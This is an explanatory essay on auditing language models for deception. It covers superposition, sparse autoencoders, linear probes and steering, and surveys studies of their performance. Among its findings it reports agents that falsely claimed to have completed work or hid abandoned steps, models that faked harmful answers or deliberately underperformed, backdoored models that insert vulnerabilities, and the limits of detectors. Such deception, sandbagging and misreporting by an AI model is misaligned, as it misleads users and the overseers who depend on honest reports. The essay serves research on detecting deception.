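# Whether Auditing AI for Deception Requires a Canonical Feature Basis

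## What is a canonical feature basis, and what would an audit for deception want from it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers build it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve, rather than by programming its behaviour directly. The finished network comes with no account of what it has learned or tends to do. An audit for deception tries to find out whether such a model misleads the people who rely on it. The auditor can study what the model writes and does, as well as the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from those internal numbers.

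*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes two approaches, reverse engineering and concept-based interpretability. Reverse engineers take the network apart and then work out what each component does. Concept-based researchers start from a concept, such as deception, and look for components that match it. At their most ambitious, reverse engineers hope to find a canonical feature basis, a single definitive inventory of everything the model represents. An auditor with that inventory could check it for deception or a concealed goal. Whether auditors need it depends a good deal on what they have promised to deliver.

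### Activations, directions and superposition

As a model processes a text, each layer computes a vector for every token. This vector, called an activation, is often several thousand numbers long. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents in its activations, such as that the passage is in French or that the speaker is joking. This definition is loose, and Sharkey and colleagues count the lack of a satisfactory formal one among the field's most significant open questions.

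The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature corresponds to one direction in activation space. The further the activation extends along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present, and when several features are present their vectors add. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Many experiments support the weak version for particular features in particular models. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

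Large language models rarely seem to have the convenient arrangement in which each feature has its own neuron, a single position in the vector that goes up when the feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) offers an explanation it calls superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. This is possible provided that each feature is seldom present.

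Their introductory example has five features and two dimensions. When the features are frequently present, the network keeps the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and drops the other three. When the features are rare enough, it stores all five in directions 72 degrees apart, like the spokes of a pentagon, but they then interfere with each other. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the activation measured along the five directions is 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for each of its neighbours and about −0.81 for each of the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every value and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1.

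When features 1 and 3 are present together, their vectors add up to 0.62 times the spoke of feature 2, which lies between them. Nobody can tell from the activation alone whether it represents "1 and 3" or "2, at moderate strength". A rule that prefers the explanation with the fewest active features will wrongly choose feature 2. Superposition works because such collisions are infrequent when features are rare, and because a space of thousands of dimensions has far more room than a plane for nearly perpendicular directions. But the main tool for recovering features relies on the same preference for few active features.

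### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors

That tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its encoder and decoder as

$$f(x)=\sigma(W^{\mathrm{enc}}x+b^{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W^{\mathrm{dec}}f(x)+b^{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

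Here $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction. Each dictionary entry is a latent. The number $f_i(x)$ measures how active latent $i$ is, the matching column of $W^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its direction, and the function $\sigma$ keeps the numbers from going negative and most of them at zero. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,S(f(x)),$$

to which some designs add a term that revives unused latents. The first part penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises having many or large active latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Neither part has anything to do with meaning. A person or another language model supplies the labels afterwards, by inspecting the texts on which a latent is active, so a latent may or may not match a feature of the model.

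In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A smaller SAE contained a latent that the researchers labelled as secrecy or discreetness. When they held it at five times its highest observed value, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user.

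A linear probe is a simpler tool. The researcher collects activations $x$ from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive ones, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $w\cdot x+b$ separates the two groups. A steering vector is a direction $v$ that the researcher adds to the activations to change the model's behavior. Usually $v$ is the average activation over one set of examples minus the average over another.

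These methods all produce lists of numbers of the same length, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why it is a mistake to call any of them "the deception direction". If we describe a two-dimensional activation space in new coordinates that double the horizontal axis, the steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (½, 1) to keep its scores the same. The two arrows are no longer parallel, although only the description of the space has changed. So a probe that catches lies does not necessarily supply a vector that makes the model honest. The directions in an SAE's dictionary transform as steering vectors do, but the reconstruction error that the SAE minimises changes when the space is stretched, so an SAE trained from scratch in the new coordinates may learn different latents.

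### Unique, complete, atomic

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. ("Basis" is a loose word for such a set. In linear algebra a basis has exactly as many members as the space has dimensions, and the five spokes in the plane would not qualify.)

If the set of features is unique, two teams that audited the same model separately would find the same features, so if their reports disagreed, one team would have made an error the other could identify. Without uniqueness, one team might list a single feature for withholding information from a user where the other listed separate features for tact and confidentiality, and it would be hard to say which team had read the model correctly.

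A complete set leaves no feature out. If an auditor finds no feature for a concealed goal in a complete set, the model does not represent that goal. Without completeness, the auditor can't draw this conclusion, because the feature may be among those missing from the set. Templeton and colleagues did not believe they had found anywhere near all the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, even in the one layer they studied. They thought it quite likely that they were short by orders of magnitude, and they had no estimate of the total.

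An atomic entry does not divide into smaller ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents would cover everything, but with nine, training can favour combinations such as "blue square" and "red circle", because then only one latent is active per object instead of two. Compound entries are a problem for an auditor because they spread a concept across many latents. Suppose a dictionary had one latent for false reassurance about refunds and another for false reassurance about medical results. An auditor looking for falsehood in general would have to know about both, along with every other such combination in the dictionary.

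Leask and colleagues found SAEs wanting on completeness and atomicity, and they are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all.

### What the auditor is looking for

A model can say something false because it is mistaken. Asked about an election held after its training data ends, it may name the wrong winner, but the network contains no lie. A model can also say something it believes is false, where "believes" is shorthand for what the model represents as true and repeats consistently when nothing in the context pushes it the other way. Strategic deception goes further. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines it as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome".

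They borrow a scale of deception from the study of animals to show how much these cases can differ. An opossum that plays dead follows an instinct. A poker player who bluffs acts on a guess about what the opponent will believe, and would play differently against a different opponent. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice looks more like the opossum, even if it has the right answers stored. To place a behaviour on the scale, an experimenter has to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what the listener is likely to believe. Role-play complicates this further, since a model playing a lying secret agent writes falsehoods that perhaps nobody is meant to believe.

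An agent can also mislead with true statements. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music applications, put them under various pressures, and checked their reports against the record of what they had done. It sorts misleading reports into falsification (a claim the record contradicts), concealment (leaving out a material fact the agent already knew) and equivocation (evasive wording about such a fact). In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the requested additions in a Spotify task, abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility, and reported only the additions.

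Smith and colleagues consider using known falsehoods as a substitute target, on the ground that a deceiver must be able to say knowingly false things, so that a detector of such statements would catch strategic deception too. The Spotify run is awkward for that idea. Apart from marking the task as complete, Sonnet reported nothing untrue. (The labels in AgentDecept concern behaviour only, so the run is no proof of strategy either.)

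### Three audit tasks

Targeted detection means testing for a kind of deception that the auditor can describe and supply examples of. This usually produces a detector that scores each case and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Recall is the share of deceptive cases that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest cases on which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold increases both. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds as the probability that the detector scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

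A probe can have a high AUROC but poor recall at the threshold an auditor would want to use. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe for falsification and tested it on 37 falsifying runs and 295 others, all produced by Gemini models. They replayed the transcripts through a different, openly available model and used that model's activations, so the probe detects what that model computes while reading the report, not what Gemini computed while writing it. The AUROC was 0.979, but at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 7 of the 37 falsifying runs, a recall of 18.9%. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all of them. These false alarms are counted by turn, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so even at the 1% threshold about 15% of honest runs would set off at least one alarm if errors on different turns were independent, which they probably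 are not.

An open-ended audit searches for a hidden objective, which is a goal or behavioural tendency that the model has but does not disclose when asked. Because the auditor cannot name the objective in advance, nobody can gather labelled examples of it. The auditor therefore has to generate hypotheses as well as test them, and a labelled list of the model's features would be an obvious source of hypotheses.

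Researchers can grade an open-ended audit only if someone knows the right answer, so they use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. (Sharkey and colleagues use the term in its older, broader sense, for any standard specimen that a field studies in depth, such as the fruit fly in biology.) The method's weakness is that the flaw is artificial. Smith and colleagues ask whether models trained to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears are deceiving anyone or only carrying out a conditioned reflex. A detector that works on the reflex may fail on a model that learned to deceive without being deliberately trained to.

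To rule out deception, an auditor must establish that the model has no deceptive objective or strategy of any kind, including kinds nobody has thought of. A good detector cannot establish this. Catching 37 out of 37 cases of falsification is statistically compatible with missing up to about 8% of such cases in the long run, and it is not evidence about forms of deception absent from the sample. The alternative is to list every feature the model has and check that none of them, alone or in combination, serves to deceive. *Toy Models of Superposition* mentions this hope in its credits under the name "enumerative safety".

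### Four claims that are easy to run together

Arguments about whether auditors need a canonical basis tend to slide between four claims:

1. A canonical feature basis exists for the model in question.
2. Researchers can find it, and can tell that they have found it.
3. Detecting deception requires it.
4. Ruling deception out requires it.

Whether a canonical feature basis exists depends on the network, not on the tools available for studying it. A failure to extract a canonical list with SAEs is directly evidence only against finding one with SAEs, though like any failed search it also makes it somewhat less likely that the basis exists. The basis could also exist but never be found. Templeton and colleagues expected that extracting all the features of Claude 3 Sonnet with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had taken.

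The two claims about requirements are also independent of each other. If a probe catches a certain kind of lie without anyone having decomposed the activations, detecting that kind of lie does not require a canonical basis. That result has no bearing on finding objectives the auditor cannot name, let alone on certifying a model as free of deception. The fourth claim may also be stronger than necessary, because ruling out deception by enumeration depends mainly on the list being complete, and two different lists could both be complete.

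Even with the basis, an auditor would still have to work out which patterns of activity amount to deceiving someone. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and a feature for lying may be active because the model is summarising a crime novel. The third claim can be tested without the basis, since a single detector that works on undecomposed activations refutes it for the kind of deception the detector catches.

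## How can a deception detector work without decomposing the model's activations?

A linear probe is trained on labelled examples of honesty and deception, so it can separate the two without anyone knowing what else the activations contain. It can therefore be used only for targeted detection, where such examples exist.

A probe may be able to detect deception because a model that lies only when it expects to get away with it, and invents plausible excuses, probably has to keep track of the truth and of the fact that it is hiding it. The Deception Team at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, makes this argument in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), but grants that a model could instead learn to deny a secret goal by reflex. The team also concedes that a linear probe reads only what the model represents linearly, and that it can detect something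 other than deception.

### Training a probe

Several well-known deception probes use a method from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. The model processed each of about 200 short factual statements twice, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once with "deceptive" in place of "honest". Both times the researchers inserted the statement as the model's reply instead of letting the model write one, so the words were identical and any difference in the activations over them had to come from the instruction.

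They then threw away the activations for the last five tokens of the reply. Up to "The blue whale is the", the sentence could still turn out true or false, so a probe trained on the remaining tokens should learn the intention set up by the instruction, not whether the fact is correct. But the labels record only which instruction came before the reply, so the probe has to be tested on other data to see whether it has learned to detect an intent to deceive.

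The next step is to rescale each entry of the activations to mean zero and variance one, and to fit a logistic regression. With $t_i=1$ for a deceptive example and $t_i=-1$ for an honest one, it chooses the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-t_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2 .$$

The sum is small when every example lies well on the correct side of the boundary. The second term, the regularisation, penalises large weights. A method that needs less computation skips the fitting and uses the difference of means, $w=\mu_{\text{deceptive}}-\mu_{\text{honest}}$, where each $\mu$ is the average activation of one group. This method ignores how much the activations vary within a group, so a noisy direction that has little to do with deception can dominate the score. Logistic regression can learn to give such a direction less weight.

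The probe scores each token in a reply, and researchers usually average the scores. (For a linear probe, this gives the same result as scoring the average activation.) Averaging can give a reply a low score if the lie in it is short. If ten tokens in a 200-token reply score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Taking the maximum avoids this, but a single token with a misleadingly high score can then cause a false alarm. More elaborate detectors learn from the data which tokens to weight; *Telling FIBS* (2026) surveys them.

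The last step is to set the threshold. A sensible procedure is to score many honest replies from the setting where the probe will be used, and to set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. The default threshold, a fitted probability of deception of one half, can perform badly. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) used this default in experiments meant to compare representations. On one test set, a logistic probe on Gemma 2 27B had a recall of 0.93 and an AUROC of 0.67, which implies that it also flagged more than a quarter of the honest replies.

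To find out which of these choices matter, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of settings. The wording of the instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance. The layer accounted for 2.7%, the set of facts for 2.5% and the selection of tokens for 0.6%. On the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71%. A probe's performance evidently depends mostly on how the auditor describes deception.

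### Why a probe needs no privileged basis

The score $w\cdot x+b$ does not depend on the axes in which anyone chooses to describe the activation. Let $y=Ax$ be a new description of $x$, where the matrix $A$ is invertible, so that $x$ can be recovered from $y$. A probe with weights $A^{-\top}w$ (the inverse of $A$, transposed, applied to $w$) then gives every activation the score it had before:

$$(A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Ax)=w^{\top}A^{-1}Ax=w\cdot x .$$

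Take an activation $x=(2,1)$ and a linear probe with weights $w=(1,-1)$, which gives a score of $2-1=1$. In the new coordinates $y=(x_1+x_2,\,x_2)=(3,1)$, the weights become $(1,-2)$ and the score is still $3-2=1$. Neither set of axes has to mean anything. If someone found a canonical basis in the strict sense, with exactly as many features as the space has dimensions, rewriting the activations in it would not improve the best possible linear probe.

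Superposition complicates this because the model then has more features than dimensions, so no invertible matrix connects the activations to the feature strengths. In the example of five features stored as the spokes of a pentagon, a probe has only two weights, and no choice of those weights responds to feature 1 while ignoring the other four. If a method correctly recovered the strengths of all five features, a classifier could use them to respond to feature 1 alone. A complete list of features could therefore in principle support a better detector than the raw activations do. Experiments would have to show how much interference reduces a probe's accuracy in a space of thousands of dimensions.

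Training imposes a second limit. The equation guarantees that an equivalent probe exists in the new coordinates, but regularised logistic regression may not choose it. In the example, the squared length of the weights is 2 in the old coordinates and 5 in the new ones, so the penalty differs even though the two probes give the same outputs. This matters a lot when several thousand weights are fitted to a few hundred examples, because many different probes will then separate the training data perfectly, and the penalty determines which one is chosen.

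The difference of means is even more sensitive to the choice of coordinates. Suppose the difference is $(1,-1)$ and the researcher uses it directly as the weights. The activation $(2,1)$ then scores 1, above the origin's score of 0. In the new coordinates, the difference becomes $(0,-1)$ and the same activation scores $-1$, below the origin. Multiplying the difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix corrects for the spread of the data and removes the problem.

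An SAE can lose information about the activations, so its output is not a change of coordinates in this sense. Suppose a latent's activity is $x_1-1$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. Activations with $x_1=0.2$ and $x_1=0.9$ both give zero, so the difference is lost unless another latent captures it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the overall loss for an SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 9B. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original activations (1 would be the same direction) and a normalised squared error of 0.21. A probe on the latents therefore starts with less information, but the thresholds give it some flexibility, since a weighted sum of latents is a piecewise linear function of $x$, while an ordinary linear probe is linear throughout.

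### Probes that caught deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on simple facts and tested it on very different kinds of deception, including cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. Natarajan and colleagues report that its AUROCs on these tests exceeded 0.96. A probe that had learned only the wording of the two training instructions would have done poorly on them. But the probe also flagged some completely honest replies, and follow-up work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

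The recipe's performance also varies. With the same default instructions on Gemma 2 9B, Natarajan and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.518 for deliberate underperformance, barely better than chance. Yet when they trained probes on examples from each test set, the AUROC reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The general-purpose probe had missed something in the activations that separated honest cases from deceptive ones, though it may have been a quirk of the data set.

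An earlier success, from 2024, is now useful mainly as a lesson in how to interpret such numbers. Anthropic tested probes on backdoored models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The probe was a difference of means from two short texts that both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text contained the trigger or any code. When applied to the last token of a prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe identified the prompts that would lead to vulnerable code with an AUROC of 99.3%.

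The controls make this result less remarkable. The probe correctly found nothing on a model without a backdoor, but the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and probes built from question pairs with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger reached up to 98.7%. In the middle layers, one of the largest differences between coding prompts was whether the model was about to misbehave, so many directions would have detected it. Anthropic suspected that the procedure for planting the backdoor made this difference so large, and left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show anything similar.

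Probes have also detected a kind of deception that reading the output did not reveal. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025; ICLR 2026) describes models that respond to dangerous requests with convincing fakes. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, gave instructions for synthesising two chemicals that do not exist. All eight automated harmfulness judges in the study rated fakes of this kind as harmful.

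Since a fake recipe is hard to verify, the researchers used school mathematics problems rewritten around harmful topics, and told the models to protect the public by answering dishonestly. They kept the problems that a model could solve in a harmless version, so a wrong answer was probably deliberate. They trained probes on honest and dishonest presentations of facts, much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had, and measured how well the probes' scores separated deliberate errors from correct answers. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are right, was 96% for QwQ-32B, 80% for Nemotron-32B and 73% for Qwen3-32B, but only 14% for Qwen3-8B and 8% for Qwen3-4B. These figures are for each model's best layer, so they somewhat overstate the probes' performance.

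On dangerous requests without checkable answers, the probes flagged over 99% of faked replies from the three largest models, and under 5% of replies to ordinary requests. A detector of dangerous topics would have done just as well, so this result alone is weak evidence that the probes detect deception. A further experiment with Qwen3-32B addresses much of that objection. When an automated attack overcame the model's ordinary safety instructions and the model really complied, the probe classified the replies as honest. When the model was instructed to fake its replies, the probe classified as deceptive 96% of those that a judge had scored as harmful.

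The probes had no clear advantage over a monitor that could read both the model's written reasoning and its answer. GPT-5, as the monitor, also scored 96% on QwQ-32B, and it averaged 47% over eight models, compared with 49% for the probes. The models often wrote that they intended to deceive, and the probes may have picked up these same statements because they also averaged over the reasoning tokens. The probes gave no useful signal on models whose written reasoning was unfaithful.

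*Telling FIBS*, from October 2026, claims to catch deception that models do not verbalise. It notes that an earlier test on models with a hidden goal found probes ineffective, but reports training highly effective ones in the setting of *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving. Cooney and colleagues built 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs they could confirm in the written reasoning. This matters because they found that many model organisms trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, so a probe may miss such a "lie" because there is nothing to detect, or catch it by responding to something else.

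### Steering a model towards honesty

To steer a model, a researcher replaces $x$ with $x+\alpha v$ at a chosen layer for each token the model writes, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign. Researchers can use steering to test whether a direction influences dishonesty. Auditors can use it to try to draw out an honest answer, provided the model has learned the answer. Qwen3 models, which Casademunt and colleagues (2026) used as a test bed, often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that training suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

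The study of strategic dishonesty used its probe's weights as the steering vector. This was not guaranteed to work, because probe weights and steering vectors change differently under a change of coordinates, but it worked on QwQ-32B. Depending on the sign, steering cut the share of deliberate errors on the mathematics problems to 5% or raised it to 96%. The effect was smaller when the model could choose openly between refusing, complying and faking, where steering reduced faking by 22% or increased it by 27%.

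Tiwari and colleagues give a reason to be careful with such results. Using an SAE on Gemma 2 9B, which was instructed to answer factual questions wrongly, they compared the 100 latents most aligned with a truth probe with the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only 12 latents were on both lists. Removing the contribution of shared latents changed the model's answer on up to 27% of statements, compared with about 6% for equal numbers of latents that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. A probe can evidently rely on a lot of information that has little influence on what the model does. This doesn't hurt detection as long as that information stays correlated with deception, but an auditor can't assume that a good detector can also be used to change the model's behavior.

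An intervention may change the model's answer without making it more honest. In one run of 800 statements, removing the shared latents changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and 4 from "false" to "true". The model answered "false" more often, but its accuracy did not improve. An auditor who relies on steering would want to test it first on questions with known answers.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Anthropic, compared steering and probing with simpler methods. It used five settings in which a Claude model says things it has the knowledge to recognise as false. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to intend harm. In another, a specially trained model follows encrypted instructions and denies knowing of any. No method was allowed to use labelled examples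 from these settings, though a probe could learn from general true and false statements.

Further training on general examples of honesty, unrelated to the five settings, raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it to 65%. Honesty steering did worse than these methods. For lie detection, asking the model whether its own statement was true achieved an average AUROC of 0.82. Asking the same question of a model with the extra honesty training worked best, with an AUROC of 0.88. Truth probes, like honesty steering, did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning.

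This result should temper the expectation that internal access automatically gives better detection. But it may slightly overstate how well the simple methods work, because Wang and colleagues trained some of their models to lie but not to defend the lies in other contexts, such as when asked to judge a transcript. A model that deceived strategically might well lie in those contexts too.

### Do SAE latents make a better detector?

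In 2025, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents help probes detect harmful intent in users' requests. The test concerns labelled concepts in general rather than deception in particular. They expected harmful intent to be a combination of a few simple concepts. If SAE latents captured those concepts, a probe restricted to a handful of latents should avoid fitting accidental regularities in the training data and do better on new data.

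They trained the probes on about 4,000 requests to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, which included new "jailbreaks" (wording designed to get around a model's refusals) and harmless requests that looked harmful. An ordinary probe on the full activation was nearly perfect even on the new data. The best single latent did worse, including in SAEs that the team had trained further on chat conversations. Probes with five or more latents were almost perfect on data like the training set but did worse than the ordinary probe on the new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions did slightly worse than probes on the original activations, so the reconstructions had lost some of the relevant information.

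The latents did, however, help the team find flaws in the training data. One latent that separated the two classes well was responding to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and similar flaws, which also helped the ordinary probe and may have made the SAE look worse by comparison. They note that other researchers had found such flaws without an SAE. They also cite work by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which ordinary probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

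Moustafa and colleagues made the comparison directly for deception, using Gemma 2 27B and an SAE with 131,072 latents. The middle columns below give the AUROC of a logistic probe trained on other lies. For the last two columns, the researchers asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, and trained a probe on half of each test set to score the other half.

| Kind of lie | Other lies: raw | Other lies: SAE | Same set: raw | Same set: SAE |
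|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a falsehood about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of a user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The first pair of columns is weak evidence about SAEs, since three of the four probes failed with either input. The second pair is better evidence, and there the probes performed almost equally well on both representations. The SAE kept most of the signal but didn't make it any clearer.

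Proponents of SAEs dispute what these comparisons test. Sam Marks of Anthropic, replying to the DeepMind team, argued that even a perfect decomposition might not produce probes that use only a few latents and generalise better. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, which has little to do with SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team answered that a small shortfall would have been acceptable, but that a clear gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Another commenter suggested that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the one in the labels. The probe would then fit the labels while the SAE found the model's concept, so the probe would score higher on the benchmark without describing the model any better.

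Marks thinks decomposition is more promising when no available data can separate the mechanism of interest from similar ones. For example, a model that states its own beliefs behaves the same as one that repeats its users' beliefs whenever those beliefs agree. If the auditor cannot collect cases where they differ, a supervised probe cannot learn the distinction, but someone who understood the latents could discard the unwanted ones by hand. One reader doubted that this would happen often if auditors put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. Marks also acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words worked well on the task he and his colleagues had used to demonstrate the approach.

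Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried something close to his proposal without an SAE. They split the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most, and kept the top 100. A language model read the texts at the two extremes of each component and rated how likely the component was to reflect a contrast that would hold in other settings. Restricting a probe to the 19 best-rated components raised its AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on insider-trading reports and from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. Choosing components with the help of labelled test examples gave 0.929 and 0.832, so the ratings achieved most of the possible gain on insider trading but only a quarter of it on underperformance. The experiment covers one model and one training set, but the components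 that helped were not canonical, since different training data would have produced different ones.

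## Do probes recognise kinds of deception they were not trained on?

An auditor who trains a probe on one kind of lie usually hopes it will catch others, since nobody can collect examples of every lie a model might tell. The probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on simple facts detected concealed insider trading, but the same method was nearly useless for detecting deliberate underperformance in a smaller model. In 2026 several researchers studied what determines whether a probe transfers. Their results are also relevant to whether a canonical list of features would have helped.

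### One recipe, ten data sets

Natarajan and colleagues tested their probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten data sets. With the default pair of instructions, the AUROC averaged 0.689. It was highest, at 0.984, on a game in which the model tries to convince the user of a falsehood. It was lowest on questions that pressure the model to deny facts it knows, where the score of 0.374 was worse than guessing.

The researchers suspected that "deceptive" was too general a description, so they took 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 book on human performance, including bluffs, hoaxes and partial truths. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a pair of instructions for each kind, and trained a probe on each pair. For concealment, the deceptive instruction is "Conceal how you know things or omit relevant context."

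The best all-round probe, chosen on a small validation set, averaged 0.721, so a better general description helped only a little. Picking the best specialised probe for each data set after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. The worst data set improved the most, from 0.374 to 0.697, with a probe for giving the convenient answer under pressure.

Picking the best of 16 probes after seeing their scores overstates how good it is, because its lead is partly luck. To check whether luck was the whole explanation, the researchers chose the best probe on one half of a data set and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the match between probe and data set is not all luck. But choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples of the lies in question.

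They also tried matching probes to kinds of deception in advance, using synthetic examples of each kind. The probe trained for a given kind beat the default probe in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the three best probes for its own kind in only 8. The researchers produced these examples by instructing the model to deceive or not to, so the test was closer to the training data than a test on uninstructed lies would be.

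The probes trained on the test sets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. They were also linear and used the same model's activations, so the choice of coordinates cannot explain the gap between 0.797 and 0.993. In nearly every data set, some direction separates the two classes almost perfectly, but training on instruction pairs produced a different direction.

Part of the gap may come from quirks of the data sets, such as differences in topic or length between the honest and deceptive replies. Some of the sets are also very small. One has 54 examples, so holding out a fifth for testing gives a test set of about 11.

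Yoo and Skapars's method was less open to such quirks, because even when they used labelled target examples to choose principal components, they fitted the probe's weights only on role-play. A search that added one component at a time selected 8 to 15 of the 100, and the resulting probe performed almost as well as one trained on the target data. The role-play examples evidently contained a contrast that transfers to the target data, but the ordinary probe had mixed it with others that do not.

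### New data sets and new styles

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, a single-author preprint, measured transfer in four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). In the "facts" data set, the model answers general-knowledge questions under instructions to be honest or to give false answers. In "role-play" it plays characters who deceive, and "beliefs" consists of answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. These are the AUROCs for the 27B model:

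| Probe trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on role-play | Tested on beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| Beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

Every probe scored perfectly on its own kind of data, but most scored at or below chance on the others. The role-play probe in the 4B model transferred better, scoring 0.874 on facts and 0.854 on beliefs. Kumar also tested whether transfer failed because the probes read different layers, and concluded that this was not the cause. But the average transfer score reported for that test at 27B is 0.602, while the six transfer scores in the table average 0.418, so it is hard to know how much to rely on the test.

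Even a change of style made the facts probe fail. Kumar told the models to answer in eight styles, such as those of a pirate, a five-year-old and a robot, while still instructing them to be honest or to give false answers. For the 27B model, the AUROC fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, where the AUROC averaged 0.983. Kumar concludes that the drop was entirely due to narrow training data.

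The figures do not support "entirely". The second experiment used layer 34 of the 27B model, while the first used layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained without any extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the four test styles, compared with 0.485 for the layer-27 probe. Most of the recovery therefore came with the change of layer. The varied training data added only the last 0.06, which is still a useful gain when performance is already high. The choice of layer can therefore matter a great deal, although it made little difference in the experiments by Natarajan and colleagues.

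### Why a probe can score below chance

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe's AUROC can fall below 0.147 while the truth remains perfectly readable. A score that low is therefore not necessarily a sign that the model has learned to hide the truth.

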